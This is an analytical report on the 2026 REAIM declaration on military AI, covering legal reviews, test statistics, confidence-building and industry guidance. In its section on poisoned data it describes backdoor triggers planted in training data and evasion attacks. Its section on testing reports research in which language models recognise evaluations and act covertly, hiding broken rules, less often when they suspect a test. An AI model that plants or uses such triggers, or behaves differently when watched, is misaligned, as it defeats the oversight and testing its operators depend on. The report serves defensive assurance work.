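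The legal reviewer decides that the software is a means of warfare because it informs targeting. No treaty bans vehicle recognition, so the review depends mainly on whether the software's use is compatible with the rules on distinction and precautions. Humanitarian law sets no numerical limit on errors, so the army has to choose one and justify it. It chooses fewer than one false mark per 1,000 civilian vehicles, with an operator checking every mark against a second source. The reviewer makes approval conditional on test results for each type of terrain and weather.

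The testers then show the system civilian vehicles from many different flights.

| Conditions | Vehicles | False marks | Upper limit (95%) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open country, dry, daylight | 3,200 | 0 | 0.09% | Approve |
| Open country, rain, daylight | 3,100 | 2 | 0.20% | Test further |
| Town, dry, daylight | 900 | 0 | 0.33% | Test further |
| Open country, snow, daylight | 400 | 11 | 4.5% | Reject |

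The rain result does not prove that the system meets the army's requirement. Two errors in 3,100 vehicles is a rate of 0.06 per cent, which is better than required, and the supplier will say that the system has passed. But a system that did not meet the requirement could easily have produced the same result by luck. The testers need at least 3,200 more vehicles without a mistake, and strictly a few more because they decided to continue after seeing the first result. The perfect score in town has the same problem, with a smaller sample.

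The army approves one use case: finding armoured vehicles in open country, in dry weather and daylight, for an operator who checks each mark. It could also build these limits into the software, so that the system turns itself off in the dark or in snow. That would keep the system to its approved use better than a line in a manual, especially in a unit that is losing. GC REAIM describes a similar technique, "enveloping", which keeps an AI system within boundaries that its designers set in advance.

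When the first snow falls in November, the units ask for the approval to be extended to snow. The supplier retrains the model on winter pictures, and the new version makes no false marks in tests on 3,000 vehicles in snow. That result alone would justify approval, but the testers also repeat the old tests, and the new version wrongly marks four combine harvesters among 3,200 vehicles in dry open country. The upper limit on the rate of false marks there rises from 0.09 to about 0.29 per cent, so the new version no longer qualifies for the original approval. The army can keep the old version for dry weather and use the new one in snow, provided that the records show which version was running on which day.

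In spring, a commander proposes connecting the software to a drone that attacks whatever the system marks. The model and its error rates would stay the same, but the legal approval required the operator's check, and without it every false mark could become an attack. This is a material change by any standard, so the army has to repeat all three checks.

### Poisoned data and disguised targets

Error rates from trials are calculated as if mistakes happen by chance, but an enemy causes them on purpose. Even a very low error rate gives little protection if the enemy can find the one vehicle in 1,000 that confuses the system and build copies of it.

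Paragraph 17 calls for protecting the "integrity, availability and confidentiality" of data, which are three standard goals in computer security. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data without permission, availability means that authorised people can get it when they need it, and confidentiality means that nobody else can get it. All three matter for a recogniser. For example, an enemy that obtains the training pictures can train a similar model and practise deceiving it in private.

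Data poisoning is an attack on integrity in which the attacker slips altered examples into a model's training data. Crude poisoning makes the model worse in general, so ordinary tests will probably reveal it. A backdoor is more dangerous because the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger the attacker has chosen. Tianyu Gu and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 with a system that recognised ordinary road signs well but mistook a stop sign with a small sticker for a speed-limit sign.

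In the example, the supplier needed winter pictures in a hurry and may have bought them from a contractor. Someone at the contractor could have added a few hundred pictures of tanks with a white stripe on the turret and labelled them "lorry". The retrained model would ignore any tank with a white stripe. None of the testers' vehicles had such a stripe, so the poisoned model would pass all their tests.

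Such attacks can be cheap. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that for about 60 dollars they could have altered 0.01 per cent of the pictures in some very large public collections, because the collections consisted of links and some of the web addresses had expired and were for sale. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of several sizes. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents. The backdoor only made the models produce nonsense, and the experiment did not establish whether more harmful behaviour is as easy to plant. Still, it suggests that a few bad examples can affect a model even when the dataset is very large, and it supports the endorsers'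 decision to mention non-state actors and terrorist groups in paragraph 17.

An attacker can also deceive the finished system without altering the data, which specialists call an evasion attack. Buchan gives the example of changing a school bus's appearance so that a system takes it for a military transport. Most armies would find it more useful to make a military vehicle look civilian. People have painted and covered vehicles to deceive human observers for more than a century, but a disguise against software may be a pattern that no person would find convincing or even notice.

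Defences exist, though none is complete. A supplier can record where every picture came from and use digital signatures to reveal later changes. The army can collect its own test pictures, keep them away from the supplier, and hire a team to test the system by attacking it. GC REAIM recommends checking datasets for manipulation and warns that the documents civilian developers use to describe models and data are not enough for military systems, which must withstand deliberate deception. A small force that buys a finished model may have no access to the training data. Its best protection is probably the operator's check against a second source, provided that source does not rely on the same model.

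### When capabilities outpace the tests

In paragraph 11, the endorsers recognise problems with reliability, security, bias and explainability, and say that "advancing the field of AI assurance" can address them. Assurance means producing evidence that justifies confidence in a system, and it includes testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), security checks and monitoring after release. The endorsers also call it "critical" to consider cyber threats and manipulation and to anticipate fast advances that "may outpace assurance methods".

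The endorsers name artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence among those advances, without defining either. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all of it. The summit's first plenary session was also about AGI, along with AI agents and human control, according to the programme that REAIM (2026) published. The chair of the Global Commission, Byung-se Yun, had written in its report that races towards AGI and superintelligence were "well underway".

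Assurance is already not keeping up with models far less capable than a superintelligence. A recogniser performs one task, so testers can list the conditions and count the errors. A general-purpose language model is harder to test because it can summarise intelligence, write code and propose a plan of attack, and nobody can list every use a staff officer will find for it. Paragraph 15's "defined use cases" therefore suit such a model poorly unless the army restricts it to a few tasks.

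Testing is also difficult because advanced models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

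This matters because models can behave differently in the two settings. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published an experiment in which they trained models not to act covertly, for example by hiding a broken rule from the user. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. The true improvement was therefore probably smaller than measured.

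The International AI Safety Report, which an international group of experts published the day before the summit opened, also found that AI models had become harder to test reliably before release, partly because more of them now distinguished tests from real use.

This undermines the calculation behind the 3,000 trials, which assumes that the system behaves in the field as it did in the test. If a planning assistant is more careful when it recognises an exercise, a perfect score shows mainly that it recognised the exercise. More trials of the same kind would not help. Testers would need exercises that the model cannot tell from real operations, or methods of examining its internal workings, and they would have to keep monitoring it after deployment. (The vehicle recogniser does not have this problem, because it has no idea what a test is.)

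The clause on superintelligence takes up only one line, and the weakness it describes affects models that armed forces can buy today. Sceptics may object that superintelligence has no place in a text about training courses and audit trails, and that it distracts from systems already in use, but both facts weaken that objection.

A more serious criticism of the clause is that it does not say what a state should do if its tests fall behind. A stricter text could have asked states not to use a system in any role for which they cannot test it adequately. GC REAIM came closer to a standard when it recommended investing enough in TEVV that decision-makers can have as much confidence in an AI system as in a comparable system without AI. A ministry that followed this recommendation would sometimes have to field an older model whose failures it understands instead of a more capable one.

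## Sharing information between states

The tests, legal reviews and risk assessments in paragraphs 14 to 16 take place inside a country's defence ministry, where foreign governments cannot see them. Neighbouring states have to guess how that country's AI systems will behave, and in a crisis they may assume the worst. Paragraphs 22 to 24 of the REAIM text contain measures to reduce that guesswork.

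### How confidence-building measures work

A confidence-building measure does not limit which weapons a state may own. It gives other states information, or a way to ask for it.

Suppose a country moves a brigade towards its border for training. Its neighbour does not know why and raises its alert level as a precaution. The first country sees the alert, thinks the neighbour is preparing to attack, and sends a second brigade. Both governments have acted reasonably on what they knew, but their armies now face each other because of a training exercise. Advance notice of the exercise could have prevented the initial misunderstanding, and a phone call could have corrected it.

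AI can add new mistakes and leave less time to correct them. In its contribution to the UN Secretary-General's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (A/80/78, 2025), Switzerland gave the example of a monitoring system that misclassifies an opponent's routine troop movements as hostile, leading the state that relies on it to take pre-emptive action. The United Kingdom warned in its own contribution that AI-driven operations could make an adversary's intentions harder to judge. For example, people who see a drone cross their border can't tell from that alone whether its software failed or a commander sent it.

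### The Vienna Document and its record

The best-known measures of this kind began in Cold War Europe. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. Inviting observers was voluntary, and no state had a right to check. In 1981 the Soviet Union announced a very large exercise, Zapad-81, without giving the number of troops.

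In Stockholm in 1986, the same states lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice to 42 days and accepted inspections they could not refuse. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk the following August. The Vienna Document, adopted in 1990 and last updated in 2011, is not a treaty either, like the A Coruña declaration. It added a yearly exchange of data on forces and major weapons. It also lets a state ask another about unusual military activity and expect an answer within 48 hours.

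The Vienna Document's record is mixed. For years officers from former enemies visited each other's exercises and knew roughly what forces the other side had. But governments also learned to stay below the thresholds. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for an exercise, just under the 13,000 that would have required them to invite observers, and Western governments believed the real number was several times higher. On 11 February 2022 Ukraine used the 48-hour procedure to ask Russia about the troops near its border. Russia did not answer and invaded on 24 February.

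No exchange of information could have stopped a government that had decided to attack. The procedure still had some value, because Russia had agreed to answer such questions, so its silence was a warning. Neighbours could infer much less from the silence of a state that endorsed the A Coruña declaration, since endorsers have not agreed to answer questions.

### The four items in paragraph 23

Item (a) concerns information about a state's policies, principles, governance structures and oversight arrangements for military AI, and its methods for legal review and risk assessment. It does not cover the results of those reviews and assessments, so a ministry could follow it by publishing the questionnaire its legal reviewers use without naming any weapon they have reviewed. The declaration also mentions military academies, which already teach much of this material. Spain told the UN that it was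 working with the British, French, German and Italian staff colleges on a shared space for AI in military education.

Item (b) encourages seminars, workshops, table-top exercises and the exchange of lessons learned. In a table-top exercise, officials talk through an invented crisis without moving any troops. For example, two neighbouring states could imagine that a surveillance drone has strayed across their border, and each team could write down what it thinks has happened and what it would do next. By comparing notes, each side learns how the other would interpret the event, without having to reveal what its own drones can do. Item (b) is probably the most useful of the four items for its cost.

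The "lessons learned" in item (b) are also the closest paragraph 23 comes to sharing information about incidents. Paragraph 18 recommends incident reporting as part of a system's records, but the declaration includes no request for states to tell one another about accidents. If one army discovers that a widely sold recogniser confuses food lorries with military ones, other buyers may not hear about it.

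Item (c) suggests "exploring opportunities" for visits to facilities or centres of excellence, which is far weaker than the inspections of 1986. Visits also reveal less about software than about tanks, which an inspector can count. A visitor to a software laboratory sees only people working at screens, and the engineers can change the program an hour after the visitor leaves. A visit can still show whether a test range has real vehicles on it, and it introduces people who may later need to phone each other.

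Under item (d), states need only consider crisis communication. With a direct line, a commander could tell the other side within minutes that a drone is out of control and that they are free to shoot it down. This requires monitoring good enough for the commander to know that the drone is malfunctioning. The other side also has to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. Even if the call is answered, it may come too late if automated systems on both sides react within seconds. Governments would have to agree beforehand on what those systems do while people are still talking.

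The declaration does not set up its own channel for states to share information. The most prominent new channel is between the United States and China, neither of which endorsed the declaration. The United States announced this channel, which is for AI incidents, in September 2026. Academics had helped prepare for it in unofficial talks between Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington. According to UNIDIR (2026), its staff met the Tsinghua centre involved in those talks while at the A Coruña summit, and they exchanged good practices on confidence-building for military AI. UNIDIR also launched a report at the summit, *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, which covers incident response and crisis management.

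### The national security condition

The phrase "consistent with national security" appears in items (a) and (c), under which outsiders would see documents or places, but not in the provisions on joint exercises or crisis communication. The declaration does not define the phrase or name anyone to judge whether a state is using it properly, so each state decides for itself and need not give reasons. Because paragraph 23 is also voluntary, a ministry that publishes nothing can still claim to be acting consistently with it.

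A treaty can limit a condition of this kind. A 1986 convention between France and Djibouti allowed either country to refuse legal assistance if it considered that helping would harm its security or other essential interests, but required it to give reasons for refusing. In 2008, the International Court of Justice held that France had breached this requirement by not giving adequate reasons when it refused to hand over a case file. States that endorse the declaration have no similar duty, so other states may never learn whether an endorser had a good reason for secrecy or simply found publication inconvenient.

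Few defence ministries would have accepted item (a) without the condition, and much of the secrecy it allows is justified. In the invented example of the vehicle recogniser, the army approved the software only for open country in dry weather and daylight. It could safely publish its review procedure, including when the lawyers become involved, what evidence they need and who may overrule them, because an enemy could do very little with that information. Australia has published a guide to its legal reviews, and the United Kingdom issued guidance called "Dependable artificial intelligence (AI) in defence" in November 2024.

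The army would have good reason to withhold the recogniser's performance limits. An enemy who learned that it makes many mistakes in snow would wait for snow. Rules of engagement are sensitive for a similar reason. If the enemy knows that operators may not approve any target within 200 metres of a hospital, it can park its rocket launchers beside one. Yearly totals are less sensitive. The army could report 40 false alarms without describing the conditions, and outsiders could still see whether the number was falling from year to year.

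Some operating details are dangerous to keep secret. If an unmanned patrol boat treats any vessel that comes within 500 metres as an attacker, foreign captains need to know that distance. The navy that owns the boat also wants them to know, unless it is seeking a confrontation. It can publish the distance without explaining how the boat recognises an approaching vessel. Item (a) does not clearly cover warnings like this, because it deals with policies and methods, not the behaviour of particular systems.

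### Whether unverified information builds trust

A government can publish an excellent policy and ignore it. Suppose a state thinks there is an even chance that its neighbour really requires a person to approve every strike. The neighbour then publishes a rule to that effect. Assume that a state which follows such a rule would publish it nine times out of ten, and that a state which ignores it would publish it eight times out of ten, because it looks good. The chance that the neighbour really follows the rule is now:

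(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

Publication raises the estimate only from 50 to 53 per cent. If inspectors could expose a false rule, so that only two in ten dishonest states risked publishing one, publication would raise the estimate to about 82 per cent. These figures are invented, but in general a statement is good evidence only if a dishonest state would be much less likely than an honest one to make it.

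Verification is harder for AI than for the forces the Vienna Document covers, such as tanks, which satellites can photograph. A drone's operator may be able to change in seconds the setting that makes it wait for human approval, and an inspector allowed to read the code would also learn how to defeat the drone.

Supporters of publication can reply that a written procedure gives outsiders something to ask about. If a ministry says that it repeats its tests after every software update, another government can ask who runs them, how long they take and what they found last time. A false answer has to be consistent with later answers and with what auditors, members of parliament and former employees say. This makes lying harder than the calculation assumes, at least in countries where such people can speak freely. Publication also lets armed forces compare their rules. Spain told the UN that developers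 should test any AI system in a different setting from the one they trained it in. An officer in a force without such a rule can ask why it doesn't have one.

Arguello argues that the immediate purpose of cooperation is to reduce "strategic opacity" and make states more predictable, even to governments that distrust them, and that it does not have to create trust. Her argument is convincing where both sides want the same outcome. Neither navy wants an accidental battle over a patrol boat, so each has a reason to state the safe distance truthfully and to believe the other's figure.

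The sceptics' argument is stronger when a state would gain by misleading others, for example about the quality of its weapons or how closely people supervise them. Much of the information in item (a) concerns supervision, so the item will probably do more to improve procedures among friendly states than to reassure rivals.

### What states told the UN in 2025

The replies in the UN report A/80/78 show how much governments were willing to disclose before the summit. In February 2025 the UN asked all its members for their views on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. The report contains the 31 national replies that arrived by 11 April, with none from the United States. Later replies are in the documents library of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, according to its *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. Bruun and colleagues point out that 73 states had replied to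 a similar request about autonomous weapons in 2024, and infer that governments have more developed positions on those weapons, or at least more capacity to discuss them.

| State | What it disclosed |
|---|---|
| France | Two tools by name: Oreille d'or, which sorts acoustic data for operators, and Resistance, which translates conversations with local people offline |
| Japan | Seven fields of use from a 2024 policy, with the detection and identification of targets first on the list |
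| South Korea | A data policy division (2022), a defence data and AI committee (2024) and an AI policy team (2025); a trial of AI to protect a peacekeeping camp in South Sudan |
| Spain | A 2023 strategy; tests under load and stress and in changing scenarios |
| Singapore | Four principles from 2021: responsible, reliable, robust and safe |
| Russia | The existence of a 2022 concept paper on AI-based weapons, but not its contents |
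| China | Its earlier diplomatic proposals; no systems |
| Israel | General principles and practical measures; no systems |
| Ukraine | That it uses military AI for self-defence; no systems |

The UN had asked for views on opportunities and risks, not for a list of systems, so a state that named none had not refused to answer. Still, the replies show fairly clearly that governments were most willing to describe principles, committees and strategies. When they named tools, they chose ones that few people would find alarming. Japan was unusually frank in putting target detection first, but it did not say which systems do this. None of the 31 gave an error rate or a rule of engagement.

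A state can take part while disclosing little, as Israel's reply shows. Israel supported legal reviews and oversight by senior officials, and described itself as a constructive voice in the debate. It did not mention the targeting systems Lavender and Gospel, although such software was clearly within the subject and journalists had already reported on both.

Russia rejected the idea of "responsible" military AI and dismissed the REAIM summits as divisive. Yet it wrote that states could build confidence by exchanging information on how they apply the 2019 principles on autonomous weapons. This is close to what item (a) recommends, so a government can oppose REAIM and still see some use in the practice.

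Others wanted to go further than the declaration later did. Indonesia proposed that states share their military AI capabilities "where appropriate", as well as their policies. Pakistan suggested that the UN keep a catalogue of such capabilities, based on information that states volunteer, and perhaps later negotiate a register. It also wanted the UN Disarmament Commission to write guidelines on confidence-building for military AI, as the commission had done for confidence-building in general in 1988. Norway more modestly asked states to publish their national strategies. More states now have one, according to a separate 2025 UN report on science and technology.

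The Secretary-General recommended regional measures. Neighbouring states are the most likely to encounter each other's drones and patrol boats, and they can adapt an arrangement to a particular border or stretch of sea. In February 2025 the defence ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) promised to exchange information on AI in defence and to share best practices.

### Shared understandings of what AI does

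States can misread even an honest disclosure if they use words differently. Suppose one country announces that it does not use AI "in targeting", meaning that no software approves attacks. Its neighbour takes this to mean that no software suggests targets either. When the neighbour later learns that software produced a list of suggested targets, it concludes that the announcement was a lie, and both countries are worse off than if the first had said nothing.

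Paragraph 22 addresses this problem by calling for shared understandings of "AI functions or capabilities across military applications". The basic terms are still unsettled. Israel told the UN that the concept of AI itself was open to a range of interpretations. The agenda for the June 2026 UN talks, UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), included the question "What is the 'military domain'?"

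States could avoid some of these problems by describing what a system does, since paragraph 22 refers to "functions". They can say whether a program finds objects, ranks them, recommends a target or attacks it, and whether a person must approve that step, without agreeing on what AI is. A table of those four functions would prevent the misunderstanding over "targeting". Russia told the UN that states should not define AI-based weapons solely by their functions, so it might object. But paragraph 22 does not call for a definition, and Russia also wants common terminology.

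### Help for countries with less expertise

Shared documents are of little use to a ministry without the staff to read them. El Salvador told the UN that countries in Latin America and the Caribbean lacked the technology and training of developed states and needed national positions before they could take an active part in the talks. Under paragraph 24, states would promote capacity-building through regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs, directories of contact points and technology cooperation.

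The directories are probably the easiest item on that list to set up, and they would also help in a crisis. A duty officer who sees an unknown drone at night needs a current number for someone who can explain it. The national focal point in paragraph 21 would be an obvious entry, if its office is staffed at night.

Regional meetings are already taking place. Chile and Costa Rica organised a workshop in June 2024 for 12 Latin American and Caribbean countries, including themselves, and UNIDIR reports that Kenya hosted REAIM's consultations for Africa in 2024 and 2025. Such meetings cost little, but they do not give a country the engineers or test data it needs to examine a system it has bought.

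Governments disagree about what else they should share. Egypt asked for technology transfer as well as training, and opposed "discriminatory export controls". Chile also wanted to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, but it called for controls to keep harmful military AI away from irresponsible actors. Paragraph 24 leaves the dispute unresolved. Its phrase "technology cooperation" could mean handing over software or holding a joint seminar, so wealthier states can support the paragraph without promising to transfer anything.

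Arguello wants capacity-building to go beyond general training and enable states to audit a system, supervise it, respond to incidents and retire it safely. These skills also matter to the buyer's neighbours. A government that cannot examine the drones it has imported does not know how they will behave near a border, so it cannot give its neighbours a reliable warning, even if it is willing to share information.

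## How defence ministries and companies put the recommendations into practice

Most of the declaration can take effect only inside defence ministries and the companies that supply them. How much an endorsing state has to change depends largely on the rules it already had in February 2026.

### Policies older than the declaration

The United Kingdom has some of the most detailed public rules. Its defence ministry published five ethical principles for AI in June 2022. In November 2024 it turned them into a directive, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, which applies across the ministry and the armed forces. Canada published a military AI strategy in March 2024 and, according to SIPRI, committed itself in it to developing "AI ethics principles". Both countries had also accepted the six principles of responsible use that NATO adopted in October 2021.

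Pakistan endorsed the declaration without a published policy on military AI. The national AI policy its government approved in July 2025 is civilian. Pakistan has shown interest in the subject, and UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) lists it, with France and Kenya, as a partner in the five regional consultations held before the summit. Its forces may well have internal rules, but outsiders cannot compare them with the recommendations.

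| Recommendation | United Kingdom (directive, November 2024) | Canada (strategy, March 2024; NATO principles, October 2021) | A ministry with no policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named official (21) | Responsible AI Senior Officers in the main parts of the ministry | A central AI office as the hub for expertise | Appoint somebody with staff and access to every project |
| Training (13) | Required for those who develop and use AI | One of the strategy's main lines of work | Write a course for each system and free units to attend |
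| Risk assessment (14) | Projects rated for ethical risk; the most serious go to the top of the ministry | Ethics principles promised | Adopt a method and decide who may accept a risk |
| Testing (15) | Required throughout the life cycle | NATO principle of testing within defined uses | Hire or borrow testers and secure the right to test |
| Audit trail (18) | Records of data, models and design decisions | NATO principle of traceability | Specify the logs before buying, then pay to store them |

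The British ministry would have to change very little. Canada's strategy covers the right subjects, but it mostly states aims, which officials still have to turn into instructions that a project manager can follow. A ministry with no policy would have to do everything in the last column. It would first need an inventory, because it cannot test or keep records on AI systems it does not know it owns. The declaration does not mention an inventory, and compiling one is harder than it sounds because AI often arrives as a new feature in software that a unit already uses.

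The British and Canadian documents came 15 and 23 months before the declaration, so it cannot have caused them. The Netherlands, France and South Korea had also begun earlier. The Dutch defence ministry has a data science and AI strategy for 2023 to 2027, France set out principles in 2019, and South Korea created its defence data and AI committee in 2024. The influence probably ran mostly from national and NATO policies to the declaration. For example, the "defined use cases" in paragraph 15 closely resemble the NATO principle on reliability, which in turn follows one that the US Department of Defense adopted in February 2020, six years before the United States declined to endorse the declaration.

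It is too early to judge the declaration by the policies that have followed it. The British ministry took 29 months to get from its principles to a directive, and the declaration was only ten months old in December 2026. Ministries that want to start now can use *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), which UNIDIR published in October 2026. It covers the technical, legal and political questions that ministries have to settle in a strategy on AI in defence.

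### The Chief Responsible AI Officer

Paragraph 21 of the REAIM text encourages states to designate a national focal point, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer, "within relevant departments". The focal point would coordinate across government, get responsible practices carried out, and cooperate with other countries.

This officer would keep the inventory, notice when the navy and the air force are separately testing the same product, and answer when a foreign ministry asks who reviews the country's AI systems. The work across government matters because the defence ministry depends on things that other departments usually control, including export licences, intelligence data and the foreign ministry's promises at the UN.

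The wording leaves it unclear whether a state should have one focal point or one in each department. Britain has a responsible officer in each main part of its defence ministry, so somebody close to a project knows it well, but a foreign official has no single person to contact. France set up a ministerial agency for defence AI in 2024, whose director could serve as a focal point, and South Korea has its committee and an AI policy team. The United States did not endorse the declaration, but its Department of Defense had a chief of responsible AI from 2022, in the office that was also in charge of spreading AI through the armed forces.

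The weakness of that last arrangement is that an office praised for introducing AI quickly has little reason to welcome an official who slows it down. Paragraph 21 gives the focal point no power to stop a project, demand test results or report to a minister directly. A state could meet its terms by adding the role to the duties of an officer who is already overworked. For the post to have much effect, the officer would need at least the right to see every project before the ministry signs the contract, and a way to take disagreements to someone who outranks the project's sponsor.

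### Research on interpretability and robustness

In paragraph 25, the endorsers invite states, industry and academia to support joint initiatives and "foundational research" on AI security and reliability, including interpretability and robustness.

Interpretability research tries to establish how a model arrives at its answers. In a well-known 2016 demonstration, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier on pictures in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, so it learned to recognise snow. They showed its answers, including its mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and ten trusted it. After the students saw which parts of each picture the classifier had relied on, only three did. A system that identified tanks by the mud around them would have the same defect, and testing it only on muddy tanks would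 not reveal it.

Robustness means a system keeps working when conditions change or someone tries to fool it. One way to improve robustness is adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly alter the training pictures in whatever way causes the model the most errors, then train it to give the right answers for the altered versions. Aleksander Madry and colleagues tested this in 2017 on a standard set of small pictures in ten categories.

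| Training | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 4% |
| Adversarial | 87% | 46% |

The method greatly improved accuracy under attack, but the model was still wrong more than half the time. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by eight points. Methods have improved since, but a ministry may still have to choose between accuracy under attack and accuracy on ordinary pictures, and the right choice depends on the use. Nobody is trying to fool software that sorts photographs of spare parts, so the ministry should probably favour accuracy on ordinary pictures there.

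Paragraph 25 is easy to support because it sets no budget. Much of the research is also useful outside the armed forces, so universities that would refuse weapons work may accept it. But the results also help opponents, because a paper on making recognition systems harder to deceive usually starts by describing how to deceive them.

### Reaching the companies

Under paragraph 26, endorsers make their national industries aware of the three REAIM texts. A ministry could do this in a week with a mailing list and a seminar.

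The word "national" is the difficulty. A new SIPRI report on the industry, which De Robertis (2026), in *Chi controlla l'IA militare?*, summarises, sorts suppliers into four groups:

- traditional arms manufacturers, such as Leonardo, Lockheed Martin and Thales;
- defence technology firms, such as Palantir, Anduril and Helsing;
- large technology companies that provide digital infrastructure, such as Microsoft and Amazon;
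- developers of general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI.

Seven of these 11 companies are American. A European ministry that buys from Palantir is buying from outside its national industry, and Palantir's home government declined to endorse the declaration. Paragraph 26 therefore makes no one responsible for telling Palantir about it.

The way companies now develop products makes the problem worse. Armed forces traditionally wrote a requirement and a manufacturer built to it. According to De Robertis, many newer firms instead fund their own research and offer governments a nearly finished product. The speed is an advantage, but the company has already chosen the training data and screen layout by the time the ministry sees the product. The ministry can then do little to make the product "responsible by design" (paragraph 9) or involve its own personnel in development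 (paragraph 13), except in later versions.

The purchase contract is the strongest means a state has of influencing a foreign company. SIPRI's February 2026 report on procurement recommends that states adapt their buying procedures to the commitments they have made and publish "clear expectations for suppliers". A company that knows two years ahead that a customer will demand complete logs can build them in cheaply, but one that learns of the demand during final negotiations will charge for it or refuse. Small countries would have more influence if several of them published the same expectations. Arguello offers a shorter tool, five governance questions to ask before signing a contract, and includes communication about incidents and secure decommissioning among the things a buyer should settle.

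The contract also has to cover what happens after delivery. De Robertis describes how licences and subscriptions can leave armed forces dependent on the supplier for software access and updates, while proprietary designs make it expensive to switch. A ministry in that position can complain about missing records, but it cannot easily change supplier. It might therefore pay for a second supplier, or insist on owning its data in a format that other companies' products can read.

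### The UNIDIR framework and the SIPRI dialogue

Paragraph 28 calls on future REAIM hosts and the wider REAIM community to strengthen links with industry, with the aim of "jointly translating principles into practical recommendations and guidance". UNIDIR had begun such work before the endorsers presented the text. According to REAIM's programme, a session on the new framework took place on the last day, about two hours before the final statement.

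UNIDIR is developing the *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* with the UN human rights office, OHCHR. The voluntary guidelines will cover areas such as design, data, testing and support after delivery, and will also set out how governments should procure responsibly and work responsibly with companies. They are based on international law, including the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should look for harm that their products may contribute to and act to prevent it.

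UNIDIR announced in February that it had launched the framework in A Coruña, but the launch came closer to the start of the drafting than the end. UNIDIR still describes the framework largely in the future tense and is looking for contributors. Those named so far are Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation, while others have chosen not to appear on the public list. None of the named contributors is a specialist defence technology firm like Palantir or Anduril, or a company known mainly for developing general-purpose models. The framework will need both kinds of company if it is to affect the systems that cause most concern.

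Before the launch, UNIDIR and OHCHR held a closed roundtable with companies at the summit. Participants discussed how customers might misuse products and where testing falls short. They spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which allows participants to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it.

SIPRI held a closed meeting in Stockholm on 9–10 September 2026 with officials from defence and foreign ministries, companies, academics, the ICRC, NATO and UNIDIR. SIPRI (2026) reports that participants compared how states and companies deal with each other during design and procurement, and how much they discuss humanitarian law in the process. The meeting produced no agreed text. It is part of a project that will recommend how states can turn their legal commitments into standards and guidance for industry.

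Companies have their own reasons to care about that law. SIPRI's *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026) addresses common questions about how it applies to them. Civilian engineers, for example, lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Repairing a server at head office does not normally count as direct participation, but adjusting a targeting model during a battle to enable a particular attack may well count. A ministry that wants to make paragraph 26 useful could start by explaining this to its suppliers.

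### The risk of regulatory capture

Guidance that companies help write may serve those companies' interests. In their essay of 26 November 2026, Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of SIPRI call this risk a form of regulatory capture, in which engagement with industry "slides into undue influence" over policies, norms and standards.

This can happen without corruption. Suppose a group of states is drafting guidance on audit trails and wants every system to store what the operator saw. A supplier says this would be far too expensive. If none of the officials can check that claim, the guidance will probably require only a log of final decisions, which the supplier's product already keeps.

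An engineer on the government's side could test the claim in a few minutes. Assume that an army has 100 screens running all day and stores a picture of half a megabyte from each one every second:

100 × 86,400 × 0.5 MB ≈ 4.3 terabytes a day, or about 1,600 terabytes a year

At an assumed 50 dollars a terabyte, the disks would cost about 80,000 dollars a year. Backups, security and staff would multiply that several times, but the total would still be small compared with the price of a targeting system. Storing pictures only when the software makes a suggestion would cost much less. The supplier may have a better objection than cost, such as the limited radio link from a vehicle in the field, which the engineer would recognise as serious.

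Governments have insisted that decisions on military AI remain theirs alone. Blanchard and Bruun reply that formal control does not guarantee independent decisions. In their view, states need "informed authority", meaning the ability to set the terms on which companies take part and to judge what companies tell them. In the example above, the officials had full authority over the text but still adopted the supplier's preference.

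The most direct remedy is for governments to employ people who can do such calculations, or to share these experts with other countries if they cannot afford their own. Other common safeguards against capture include publishing what companies submit, having independent experts review a draft, giving civil society enough money to take part, and setting rules for officials who leave to work for a supplier. Closed meetings make some of these safeguards harder to apply. There is a good reason to hold them, since companies speak more frankly in private about their products' failures, but outsiders then cannot trace a weak sentence in the guidance to the company that wanted it. UNIDIR could reduce the problem by publishing each draft and the reasons for major changes, even if some contributors stay anonymous.

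The case for involving companies is still very strong. Many states told the UN in 2025 that commercial firms often develop and maintain military AI, so involving them can keep rules technically realistic. Only the developer may know which pictures a model learned from, what changed in the last update, or whether other customers have reported the same fault. A rule written without that knowledge could require the impossible, such as a complete explanation of every answer from a large language model, and armed forces would then ignore it.

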